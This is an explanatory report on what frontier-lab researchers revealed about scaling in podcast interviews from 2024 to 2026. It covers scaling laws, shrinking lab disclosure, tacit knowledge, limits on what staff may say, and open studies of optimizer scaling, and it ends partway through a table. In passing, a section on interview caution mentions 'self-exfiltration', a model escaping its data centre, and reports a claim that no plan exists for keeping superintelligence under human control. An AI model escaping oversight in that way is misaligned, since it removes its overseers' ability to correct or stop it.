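# What frontier AI researchers revealed about scaling in podcast interviews, 2024–2026

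## Why did podcasts become a source on how AI models are scaled?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train some of the most capable AI models. For years they explained their methods in research papers. From about 2023 they published less about how they built their best models, while some of their researchers discussed the work on podcasts for one to three hours. Dwarkesh Patel, who has a computer science degree but has never worked for a lab, hosts one of the most popular of these podcasts. Forecasters and AI safety researchers have since used such interviews as evidence of how models improve and how fast the research moves.

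In March 2024, for example, Patel interviewed two working researchers in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*. Douglas worked on Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of models, and Bricken worked at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Patel asked how much more effective a researcher Douglas would be with ten times as many AI chips. Douglas guessed that the Gemini programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute or something like that".

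"Compute" means computing power. If Douglas was even roughly right, the pace of AI research depends heavily on the supply of chips, and one can try to estimate how much that pace changes when a government restricts chips or a company buys ten times as many. But Douglas was one researcher guessing on the spot about one programme, and he hedged twice in a single sentence. People took such guesses seriously partly because the labs were disclosing less and less about these matters in their official documents.

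### How a lab builds a model

Scaling means improving a model by increasing what goes into it: parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), training data and compute. Labs spend heavily on it because the results are fairly predictable. A clear published case is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the training of GPT-4 began, OpenAI fitted a curve to a series of much smaller models:

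L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The constants a and b come from the fit (b is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows), and c is the level the loss can't go below, however much compute is used. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, even though the small models had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

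Most of that compute goes into pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, in which a model goes through an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next piece of it. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model makes attempts at a task, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that were rewarded well more likely. For GPT-4, the rewards came from human feedback. Douglas mentioned a weakness of this method to Patel, which is that people tend to prefer longer answers even when they are no better. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program judges the attempts instead, for example by comparing a maths answer with the correct one or running a test on a piece of code.

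Serving customers, training the main models and running experiments all compete for a lab's chips. Patel described this division in a question and Douglas agreed with it, but neither gave figures for the shares. Douglas said every pre-training team has to choose between its research programme and "scaling the last best thing that you landed on". He argued against putting nearly everything into small experiments, even when compute for research is short, because a change that helps a small model can hurt a large one, and a team that never trains a large model will not find out.

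### What the labs stopped publishing

The GPT-4 report is also notable because OpenAI explained in writing why it was withholding details. OpenAI named the general type of model and the two stages of training, but declined to give the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the training method or how it had built the dataset. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI even drew its scaling curve in a way that hid how much compute it had used. The horizontal axis measures compute relative to GPT-4, which is set at 1, so readers can see the shape of the curve but not the size of the run.

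Google DeepMind followed two years later. According to an April 2025 Financial Times story, reposted on Slashdot as *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company was holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved to be published. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said, referring to the 2017 Google work that introduced the architecture of today's language models. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release papers that would help a competitor or make Gemini look bad beside other models. If they were right, DeepMind's published papers underrepresent both kinds of result and are not a fair sample of its research.

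Several groups have tried to measure the change. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Training data and training compute were among the subjects developers disclosed least about. The averages are not directly comparable, because the team had rewritten the questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Individual companies' scores also fell, with OpenAI losing 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5, though the new questions make those comparisons uncertain too. The clearest evidence is that AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

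Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to a publishing record for 2026, although its figures stop at the end of 2025. Developers released 80 of that year's 95 notable models without the training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. As a result, reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, though Stanford HAI thinks the actual counts probably kept growing. In June 2026, The Information was still reporting that frontier AI companies were moving to cut back the research they publish.

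Counts of conference papers provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the percentage of papers with industry funding has fallen 14% since 2020. Both counts cover industry as a whole, most of which is far from the frontier. The yearly number of papers at the five conferences also grew tenfold over the decade, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers.

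In the Coakley data, industry papers from 2018 on usually documented their code, data and hardware better than academic papers did. One explanation the team offers is that companies now submit work that no longer gives them an edge. If so, companies can document their published work well while keeping secret the work that matters more to competitors.

### What a paper would have left out anyway

Even a lab that published all its research would leave out some tacit knowledge, which is know-how that practitioners use but have not written down or cannot fully write down. The physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people ride bicycles and recognise faces without being able to state the rules they follow.

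Laboratories rely on tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), the sociologist Harry Collins followed physicists who wanted to measure how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing after it is set vibrating. For about 20 years, a group in Moscow had reported extremely long ringing times. No Western laboratory could repeat the measurement until the summer of 1999, after a team from Glasgow had visited Moscow and a Moscow physicist had twice come to work in Glasgow. Collins classified the kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on during such visits, and four of them apply well to AI labs.

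Concealed knowledge is what scientists could write down but do not, because they want to keep the tricks of the trade to themselves or because the journal has no room. Examples include GPT-4's size and Google's method for letting a model take in a million tokens (pieces of text) at once. When Patel asked whether Google had found a more efficient method or was just using more compute, Douglas, who had worked on it, replied "who knows what Google is doing for its long context game?" and then discussed the general mathematics of the problem.

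A more innocent reason things go unsaid is mismatched salience: experts and outsiders attend to different things, so the expert doesn't think to mention something and the outsider doesn't know to ask. Douglas, for example, thought most people would be surprised at how much of AI research goes into understanding why an idea failed. Outsiders may picture the work as having clever ideas and coding them up.

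Ostensive knowledge has to be shown. A new researcher might learn which wobbles in a training curve are harmless by sitting next to someone who has seen hundreds of them, but not from a written description. Unrecognised knowledge is a habit whose importance nobody has noticed. For example, a team might start every run with settings copied from an older project, without knowing that its results depend on one of them. The team therefore cannot report that dependence in a paper or on a podcast.

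Collins counts concealed knowledge as tacit in a broad sense. For AI companies, it is better to separate concealed knowledge from knowledge that is hard to put into words. A company can choose to reveal what it has concealed, but it can't put a researcher's skill at reading a curve into writing just by deciding to.

Interviews help with some of this but hardly at all with the rest. They work best for mismatched salience, where an expert leaves something out because it seems too obvious to mention, since a persistent interviewer can keep asking about it. Patel did this when he pressed Douglas to say what was "concretely happening" between an observation and the finished code. Interviews can also bring out concealed knowledge, if the speaker is willing to share it and the employer allows it. But a podcast can't replace time at the apparatus, where the Glasgow physicists spent 90 hours with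 their visitor in one week.

A podcast listener may come to trust researchers too easily. The Glasgow team came to believe the Moscow results after a few days of watching how carefully the Russians worked, months before anyone in Glasgow saw a high measurement. The team turned out to be right, but they had seen the Russians at work, whereas a listener is judging people who talk well about their work.

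Not all of these remarks are leaks. A leak is concealed knowledge passed on without the owner's permission. The Financial Times story rested on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web (2025), and if they spoke without the company's permission, they leaked. The figure of about one trillion parameters for GPT-4, which Bricken repeated to Patel as something other people claimed, may also have started as a leak. A named employee who speaks on the record with the employer's approval is not leaking. Douglas's remark about failed ideas was not a leak either, because the information was probably never secret and nobody had asked for it.

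### Who was talking

The social setting explains much of why researchers discussed scaling on podcasts. American Affairs' *Between Hype and History*, a review essay from spring 2026, describes a small world in San Francisco where researchers at rival labs often studied together or once worked for the same company, and where information travels through conversation, group chats, shared documents and informal blogs. Patel made part of that conversation public. He introduced Douglas and Bricken as good friends, and wrote that listeners would be shocked by how much of his knowledge of the field came from talking with them. Their friendship probably helped make them candid, but it is also a reason to read the interview with some care, since friends seldom cross-examine each other.

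A speaker's position affects what they know and how freely they can discuss it. Chief executives know their company's plans but also have to persuade investors to back them. Working researchers know their own area in detail. Former staff may feel freer to talk, but their knowledge becomes outdated after they leave. Independents such as Andrej Karpathy can speak freely but don't see any lab's current experiments. The table sorts some of Patel's main interviews into these groups; "by" marks the latest possible date.

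| Date | Speaker | Employer and role at the time | Kind of speaker | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2024 | Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind, head | Chief executive | Testing ideas at increasing scale |
| March 2024 | Sholto Douglas | Google DeepMind, researcher on Gemini | Working researcher | Long contexts, experiments, compute |
| March 2024 | Trenton Bricken | Anthropic, interpretability researcher | Working researcher | How models store and combine information |
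| By October 2025 | Dario Amodei | Anthropic, head | Chief executive | Why scaling laws hold |
| By October 2025 | Jared Kaplan | Anthropic, co-founder | Company founder | Why scaling laws hold |
| By spring 2026 | Andrej Karpathy | No frontier lab | Independent | What scaling alone can achieve |
| By spring 2026 | Richard Sutton | No frontier lab | Independent | What scaling alone can achieve |

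In October 2025 Patel and Gavin Leech published *The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025*, a book drawn from more than a hundred recorded conversations. It includes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as well as researchers. The guests are often frank about what they do not understand. When asked why scaling laws hold, Amodei answered "we still don't know". Their predicted dates for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area, range from 2025 to 2040, and some declined to give one.

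The usual complaint about the book, that it includes only insiders, is overstated. The reviewer in American Affairs, who admires the book, calls it "a community talking to itself" and notes that it leaves out Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who regards large language models as a dead end, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling. But François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI test of machine reasoning, argues at length in the book against the view that current models are truly intelligent, and Patel later interviewed Karpathy and Sutton, who are both more cautious about scaling. The reviewer responds that even those two expect AI to be at least a trillion-dollar industry.

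The narrow range of speakers matters more for some questions than for others. Only insiders can say how Google divides its chips, but the absence of critics is a real loss for judging whether more chips will keep producing better models. The book is also weaker as evidence because Patel arranged the excerpts by theme, lightly edited the speech and put the speakers' biographies in an appendix. The original transcripts are better for working out what a speaker was in a position to know, and when.

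## What can a lab researcher say on a podcast, and what is held back?

A researcher who knows how a lab trained its best model may be unable to discuss it on a podcast. The employer usually has to approve the interview, communications staff may edit it, and the researcher has reasons to avoid some subjects and emphasize others.

### Permission and edit rights

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind described this process in the comments under Buteau and Bagiński's *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. Buteau and Bagiński write that many people who join AI labs hoping to make AI safer think the labs are in a race that is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment, and would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence. The post urges them to say so in public.

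The DeepMind researcher said an interview is riskier for an employee than a blunt post on social media. The researcher guessed that large companies decide who may speak to the media partly by whom they trust not to give journalists a damaging headline. Communications departments often require the right to edit a podcast before it goes out, and the podcast's makers have a reason to accept the cuts because they usually want to interview other people from the same lab. A guest who causes trouble with one blunt answer may not get permission again. The researcher thought a company might fire someone who kept going on prominent podcasts against instructions and making the employer look bad, but wasn't confident even of that.

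The researcher's approach was to say only true things, take care with the contentious parts, and avoid subjects on which they could say nothing worthwhile. Jargon helps, because "self-exfiltration" is harder to turn into a hostile headline than "escaping the data centre". The researcher admitted that, as a result, people who took a recent interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast as the researcher's full opinion might draw wrong conclusions.

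Much of this is one employee's guess about how large companies behave. The admission about the 80,000 Hours interview is better evidence, because the researcher was describing their own conduct and had nothing to gain by admitting it.

Another commenter replied that this kind of silence misleads the public. The commenter argued that most people who listen to safety researchers on podcasts hear cheerful optimism and conclude that the scientists have things under control. The commenter suggested that a guest could mention in passing, in a friendly tone, that the situation is reckless and that stopping would be better, then return to the technical discussion rather than denounce the industry for two hours. If a company withdrew permission over such a remark, the commenter thought the researcher should consider resigning and publicly explaining why.

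The DeepMind researcher saw the restrictions as ordinary corporate caution. The people who approve interviews are responsible for protecting the company's image, not for judging whether the world needs to hear about a danger. The researcher also thought media work was a small part of the good a safety researcher could do inside a lab.

The two disagreed mainly about whether a view on extinction is like any other opinion an employer might prefer staff to keep private. The commenter said it was different because many of the field's most eminent people share the worry and companies cite their safety research as a reason to carry on. That seems right for interviews about safety research, since the audience wants to learn how worried to be. The distinction matters less when a researcher is explaining how a lab divides its chips. In either case, a researcher's calm in a technical interview is poor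 evidence that they are calm about where the technology is going.

### Contracts and talk of extinction

Some limits come from employment contracts. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* summarises a November 2026 Washington Post report on a dispute at DeepMind. Staff had signed agreements not to disparage the company, even after leaving. Google told the Post that it didn't plan to enforce them against former staff, and it had begun removing the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many employees had to sign to get the job and that dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause. One of them said that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

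The A.V. Club calls the clause an NDA, but non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements restrict different things. A non-disclosure agreement protects secrets, such as a training method, while a non-disparagement agreement can stop someone from making a criticism that reveals no secret, such as that the company is moving too fast. Former staff are therefore less independent than they look. They may speak freely about technical matters that are already public but still hesitate to say that their old team's research was badly run.

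In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already asked AI companies, in an open letter, to let former employees publicly raise concerns about risk. They wrote that the companies held "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do and how well their protective measures worked, according to *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction* (Robson, 2024).

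In September 2026, a former DeepMind communications officer described limits on discussing extinction risk at the company. A complete ban would be hard to reconcile with DeepMind's public record. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that a 145-page DeepMind safety paper gave risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples of severe harm. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Fortune (2026) interviewed Ibrahim in August 2026.

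But companies have the most control over long papers and executive interviews, so they could allow these while still limiting what other staff say. The DeepMind researcher who warned in September 2026 that AI could "kill all humans" had already left the company, according to the headline of CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026). That is consistent with limits on ordinary staff, although one person's timing is weak evidence.

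Anthropic seems to let its staff speak more freely about risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger publicly put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. If Anthropic staff are freer to say such things, a listener can infer more from an Anthropic researcher's silence about risk on a podcast than from a Google researcher's.

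Communications staff shape both what a company says and what it leaves out. Dex Hunter-Torricke worked on DeepMind's public messaging in the years after ChatGPT's release, and left in late 2025 to campaign for reining in the industry. "I only told half the story," he says in TIME's *He Did PR for Zuckerberg, Musk and Google*. His new career gives him a reason to criticize his old one, but he is also admitting a fault in his own work.

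People who have left a lab also hold things back by choice. *Why I left Google DeepMind* is by someone who resigned after Google agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The essay is highly critical of Google, but the writer never quotes private remarks without permission and describes private conversations as briefly as possible. A researcher with the same scruples would leave out much of what colleagues say in private.

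### Refusals in the transcripts

Listeners can't tell what a communications department has cut, so the only filtering visible in a transcript is a guest declining to answer.

Sholto Douglas withheld details in both of his best-known interviews with Patel. In 2024 he deflected the question about Google's long inputs. In 2025, after moving to Anthropic, he declined to say how labs weigh paying people to write more detailed guidance for a model against spending more compute on letting it learn by trial and error. Knowing how much of one replaces the other would help a competitor decide what to buy.

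Douglas talked readily about why ideas fail and how teams divide their chips, so his reluctance to answer two narrower questions suggests that the answers had commercial value. It doesn't show what the answers were or prove that his lab had made a secret breakthrough.

### Sulaiman Ghori's departure from xAI

In January 2026, Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer who had been at Elon Musk's xAI for less than a year, talked for 71 minutes on the podcast *Relentless*, and within days he was no longer at the company.

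IBTimes UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job* reports that Ghori said the land lease for xAI's data centres was technically temporary because this was the fastest way to get permits and start building. He compared the permits to those for travelling carnivals. The subject was awkward for xAI, which was already being criticised for running at least 35 gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, allegedly without the proper permits. Ghori also said that one person with about 20 AI agents was rebuilding the company's core production APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses its systems. Colleagues had several times asked him about an absent teammate who turned out to be an AI.

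The headline attributes his departure to the podcast, but the article reports only that "many believe" xAI dismissed him for being too candid. Business Insider's *10 quotes about xAI and Elon Musk from the engineer* is more careful, reporting that it was unclear whether the departure was related to the interview. Neither xAI nor Musk commented, and Ghori did not respond. The speculation came from outsiders, including the YouTuber MrBeast.

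xAI was losing people quickly at the time. By March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, nine of the eleven co-founders other than Musk had left since 2024, and about a dozen senior engineers had gone as well. One co-founder, Greg Yang, stepped down a day after Ghori because of Lyme disease.

The timing of Ghori's departure is some evidence of a link to the interview, despite high turnover at xAI. Even if half of a company's staff left every year, a particular engineer would have only about a 1.3% chance of leaving in a particular week. Ghori had also been praising xAI and looking for new hires just days earlier, which would be odd if he was planning to leave. But journalists wrote about him because he left. With turnover that high, about one podcast guest in 75 would leave within a week by chance, and journalists would not report that the other 74 stayed. A link is plausible, but nobody in a position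 to know has confirmed it.

Researchers at other labs who believe that Ghori lost his job because of a podcast may have become more cautious in interviews, whether or not that belief is true.

### What speakers and hosts stand to gain

Researchers' motives can also distort what they do say. Ghori was recruiting, so he had a reason to make xAI sound fast-moving and exciting. He said the AI agents were "very good" and that the arrangement was working well. His story about the missing colleague sounds like an embarrassing admission, but it also advertises how much work xAI's agents were doing. Recruiting therefore tends to inflate estimates of how fast a lab moves and how much AI already helps it.

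What a researcher says on a podcast can make a lab sound more principled than it is. Nick Joseph, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on a podcast that the company publishes its safety research in as much detail as it can, so that other labs can reproduce it. Another co-founder, Chris Olah, described a more guarded policy, in which Anthropic decides case by case, weighing the safety benefit of a release against the risk of speeding up AI progress. Joseph's version would appeal more to a safety researcher choosing an employer.

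Speakers whose labs are raising money can be expected to overstate what more compute will achieve, since compute is much of what the investors' money buys. When Musk appeared on Patel's podcast in 2026, he was very enthusiastic about data centres in space. Fortune reported that Musk said SpaceX acquired xAI in order to build them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opened *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* by discussing "bounded distrust", the idea that one can learn from an unreliable source by working out which kinds of statement it is likely to get wrong. This idea clearly applies to Musk's claims about the economics of orbital data centres.

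Fundraising is a less convincing explanation for talk of catastrophe. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's statement as either a public relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Although a warning that AI might kill everyone implies that the product is powerful, "we have no plan for controlling it" is a strange thing to tell investors. Geoffrey Hinton, who has no AI company to promote, has also put the chance of extinction at 10–20%.

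Competition between labs mostly makes guests say less. It could also tempt them to exaggerate their lab's lead or steer competitors toward a bad idea, but an outright lie would be risky because former colleagues at other labs could recognise it.

Apart from any friendship with the guest, a host needs an interesting episode and future guests from the same companies, so the host has more to gain from getting the guest to give a striking number than from scrutinizing it.

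Douglas's guess that ten times the compute would give a fivefold speed-up shows how these pressures combine. A researcher who wants more chips for the team has a reason to guess high. A friendly host had asked for a number, so Douglas gave one when he could have said that he didn't know. Rivalry probably had little effect here, because a rough guess without supporting data would hardly help a competitor. If these motives biased the figure, they probably made it too high, but the size of the bias is unknown.

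### Why technical detail gets through more easily

These filters restrict some topics more than others. The DeepMind researcher was describing a system for avoiding bad publicity, and reported taking special care when an interview was not purely technical. A remark about permits or the end of the world is far more likely to attract hostile coverage than one about the pitfalls of small experiments.

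Podcasts are useful for learning about scaling because much of what listeners want to know is too mundane to embarrass a company. A guest who is guarded about the risk of human extinction can still be quite open about how experiments fail, so a lack of alarm in an interview shouldn't count heavily against its technical content.

Communications staff can recognise a bad headline, but they may not notice when a passing comment about training reveals a trade secret that would save a competitor months of work. The guest probably has to make much of that judgement in the few seconds after a question, sometimes two hours into a conversation with a friend. Technical secrets may therefore slip out more often than opinions that would upset the press office, and a listener without a technical background could easily miss them.

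## What did the interviews show about how labs choose experiments?

In March 2024, Patel pressed Sholto Douglas for specifics, and Douglas described how a lab tests its ideas. He warned that he had worked mostly on inference (running a trained model quickly and cheaply) and only part of the time on pre-training research. He probably knew pre-training less well than colleagues who worked on it full time.

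### From a list of ideas to a large run

Douglas described the process in general terms. As a made-up example, suppose someone proposes a new optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training text.

Douglas said many researchers have long lists of ideas, and that choosing the few worth testing, "under very imperfect information", is harder than thinking of them. He thought good research often starts from a known weakness of the current models. If the last large run was unstable, for example, an optimizer expected to make training more stable would move up the list.

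The team then trains a small model with the new optimizer and compares it with a model of the same size trained in the usual way. If the new optimizer does better, the team repeats the comparison at larger sizes. It then has to guess from the trend in the results whether the advantage will last in a model much larger than any it has tested.

Results often disappoint, and the team has to work out why. The idea may be wrong, or the code may have a bug. Researchers guess at an explanation and then look for an experiment to test it. Douglas called this probably the most complex part of the job. Trenton Bricken, then at Anthropic, said the number of experiments needed to get a meaningful result was "crazy".

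Finally, the lab risks a large run on the surviving changes, and it may combine many of them. According to an attendee's notes from a question session on Gemini 3, published by gdymind, the model's improvements came from many small ideas, each contributing perhaps 3%, 5% or 8%. The notes are second-hand, and it's unclear from them what the percentages measure. But they are consistent with Douglas's 2024 interview with Patel, in which he agreed that progress would come from more and more researchers finding small improvements that add up.

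Douglas left out the numbers a competitor would most want, such as the sizes at which Google tests an idea and the share of ideas that pass each step.

### What the GPT-4 curve leaves out

To explain why the information is imperfect, Douglas pointed to the smooth curve that had predicted GPT-4's loss. OpenAI fitted the curve to models it had trained by the same method as GPT-4, so it shows how well one method will do with far more compute. A researcher choosing between two optimizers needs to know which will do better at that scale, and this is harder to predict.

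Suppose that with the old optimizer, the loss falls by 10% each time compute grows tenfold. With the new one, the loss starts 3% lower but falls by only 9% each time. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes.) The new optimizer still has the lower loss at 100 times the original compute. The losses are equal at about 570 times, and at 10,000 times the new optimizer's loss is about 1.4% higher. Even though both curves are smooth, a team that stopped testing at 100 times would choose the worse optimizer for a run at 10,000 times.

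Loss falls so slowly with compute that closing even a 1.4% gap takes a lot of compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute.

Patel suggested that for every smooth curve in a technical report, the lab had many other runs that stopped improving. Douglas agreed that there are "all these other lines that go in different directions". Readers who see only the published curve can't tell how many methods the lab tried and dropped, and they might overestimate what the curve predicts, although OpenAI did say in its technical report that some capabilities remained hard to forecast.

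This is why Douglas wanted labs to keep making large runs. Large models also have properties that small ones lack, and the problems that appear in them shape the next round of research. He also worried that a team could keep making small models more efficient while gradually moving away from methods that produce a good large one. In the invented example, a team that adopted the new optimizer after its small tests might spend months on improvements that only work with that optimizer.

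### Speed, simplicity and taste

Bricken said his team had far more ideas than it could test and had to be ruthless about priorities. Douglas agreed, and said this ruthlessness separated much of the best research from work that didn't succeed. This is hard to follow as advice because neither described an attractive idea they had dropped or explained how they knew to drop it.

Douglas said the best researchers he had seen could all try small experiments extremely fast. "Cycle time separates people," he said. Each result helps researchers decide what to test next, so someone who gets an answer in a day can make several corrections while a colleague waits a week for one answer. Running many experiments in parallel helps, but it can't fully make up for slow feedback. Douglas said big teams lose some of this speed because a codebase that supports many researchers becomes complicated.

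He illustrated the point with a story about Alec Radford, who did much of OpenAI's pioneering work on language models. He had heard that Radford works mostly in a Jupyter notebook, a document for running code a piece at a time, and that someone else turns the results into production code. The story is hearsay, since Douglas worked for a competitor and introduced it with "I've heard". Patel still based a question on it a few minutes later, about how AI might speed up research, and added that Radford "apparently" already had the equivalent of an AI coding assistant.

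Douglas also recommended preferring simple solutions, because much of the field's early theory no longer held. He said newcomers from a particular academic background tend to apply the methods they already know, whereas the best researchers borrow from reinforcement learning, optimization theory and engineering.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its post-training team, gave a similar answer in May 2024. Post-training is the work done on a model after pre-training, including reinforcement learning. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Patel asked him what makes someone good at reinforcement learning research, which Patel had heard was very finicky. Schulman said that good researchers know something about every part of the process, from the algorithms to how human annotators label data, and are curious about all of it. He said they let experiments change their minds but also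 reason from first principles, for example by asking what the ideal training data would be if learning worked as it should.

Schulman also pointed out that small experiments can make a good idea look bad. Patel had asked whether training on one kind of material, such as code, improves a model at something else, such as reasoning in ordinary language. An improvement that doesn't appear in a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, might still appear in a larger one, because small models rely more on memorizing and large ones can learn representations that several tasks share. These mistakes are harder to discover than the ones Douglas described, because a lab finds out that it accepted a bad idea when a large run disappoints, but it may never test a rejected idea at that scale.

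Patel ended his November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever by asking what research taste is. Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, said he looks for beauty, simplicity and the right kind of inspiration from the brain. He said the brain's folds probably don't matter but its huge number of neurons probably does, so the neuron was a good thing to copy. When an idea has all three qualities, he forms a "top-down belief" that something like it has to work. That belief keeps him going when an experiment contradicts it, because the result may just be due to a bug.

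All three valued judgement as well as data, and Douglas and Sutskever both favoured simplicity. They differed over how much a failed experiment should count. Schulman wanted experiments to change a researcher's views, and Douglas admired people who don't get attached to a familiar solution. Bricken compared the field to evolution, which tries variations and keeps what works. Sutskever was more willing to trust an idea over a result. These views are partly compatible, since a researcher can be sure that a network should learn from experience and still abandon any particular method for achieving this.

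Sutskever's approach is risky for anyone whose beliefs are wrong, because they can explain away every failure as a bug. Patel asked him about taste because several of his beliefs had led to major successes, such as GPT-3 and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom. Researchers who were just as stubborn about a bad idea are seldom asked about theirs. Sutskever also had a company to promote. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he was telling people a new age of research would begin in 2026. Taste would presumably matter more in that age.

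### Tests in open research

Outsiders can't inspect the labs' abandoned runs, but academics have tested whether small-scale gains hold up at larger scale. Optimizers are one of the best-studied cases. Most developers have used AdamW, which calculates the adjustment for each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon treat the parameters in a layer as a matrix and use its structure to calculate the adjustments.

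In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared eleven optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each one carefully and estimated that AdamW would have needed about 1.4 times as much data to match the loss of the best new optimizers in the smallest models, but only 1.1 times as much in the largest. A curve fitted to the results predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though the team didn't train a model of that size. The ranking could also change during training, so a researcher who stopped runs early to save compute might pick the wrong optimizer.

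This looks like the pattern Douglas described. But three months later, Qiu and colleagues found that Muon and two similar optimizers kept an advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They attribute the difference mainly to how researchers set the learning rate and weight decay as models grow. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment, and weight decay steadily pulls the parameters towards zero.

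For Muon, Qiu and colleagues derive the rule

learning rate ∝ √(d_out / d_in)

where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs of a layer. If a model becomes twice as wide, both numbers double in a typical inner layer and Muon's learning rate should stay the same. AdamW's should halve. In both cases, weight decay should halve too. When the team applied AdamW's rule to Muon, Muon's advantage in the largest model fell below 1.1 times. When they left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the advantage also shrank quickly. Someone who saw only those runs could easily have concluded that Muon doesn't scale.

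Wen and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by fitting formulas for how the best settings change with size. They checked the formulas with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW, so Muon's settings may have been slightly wrong at that size. The two teams also used different data and batch sizes, which makes it hard to say who is right. Neither trained a model close to frontier size. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, was trained with a version of Muon, so at least one company thought it worth using at that scale.

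The dispute is good evidence for what Douglas said about failed ideas. Two careful teams worked openly and still disagree about whether an advantage faded because of the optimizer or its settings. Sutskever's example of a hidden bug poses the same problem, but here researchers didn't have to rely on intuition alone, because Qiu and colleagues could change the settings one at a time and measure the effect.

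It is less clear how often gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's Transformer architecture with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A small test would therefore have shown that the Transformer was better but greatly underestimated its advantage at larger scale. By contrast, the advantage of a modern Transformer over one without the main later improvements hardly changed with scale.

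That fits Douglas's remark that the trend had held for some changes and not for others. But the evidence comes from tiny models, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also found that improvements overlap. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. If this holds for large models, a lab that stacks many small ideas has to test them in combination, because multiplying the individual gains would overestimate the next model's performance.

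The clearest published case of a small-scale result that went wrong concerns how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and his colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows roughly as compute to the power 0.7. By that rule, a developer with 1,000 times more compute would make the model about 135 times larger and use about 7 times more data. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 32 times each in this example, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling.

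According to Gundlach and colleagues, the two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested but diverge in larger models. They estimate that by 2023 the newer rule had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. This assumes that developers had followed the old rule, which is uncertain. Later researchers traced the old rule's error partly to the small size of the original models. Kaplan's team had warned that its equations contradicted each other far beyond the sizes it had studied.

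### What a listener could use

Collins's categories of knowledge help distinguish remarks an outside researcher could act on from those that only show how much the labs know.

| Disclosure | Kind of knowledge | What a listener could do |
|---|---|---|
| Working out why ideas fail takes much of the effort (Douglas) | Mismatched salience | Reserve time and compute for investigating failures |
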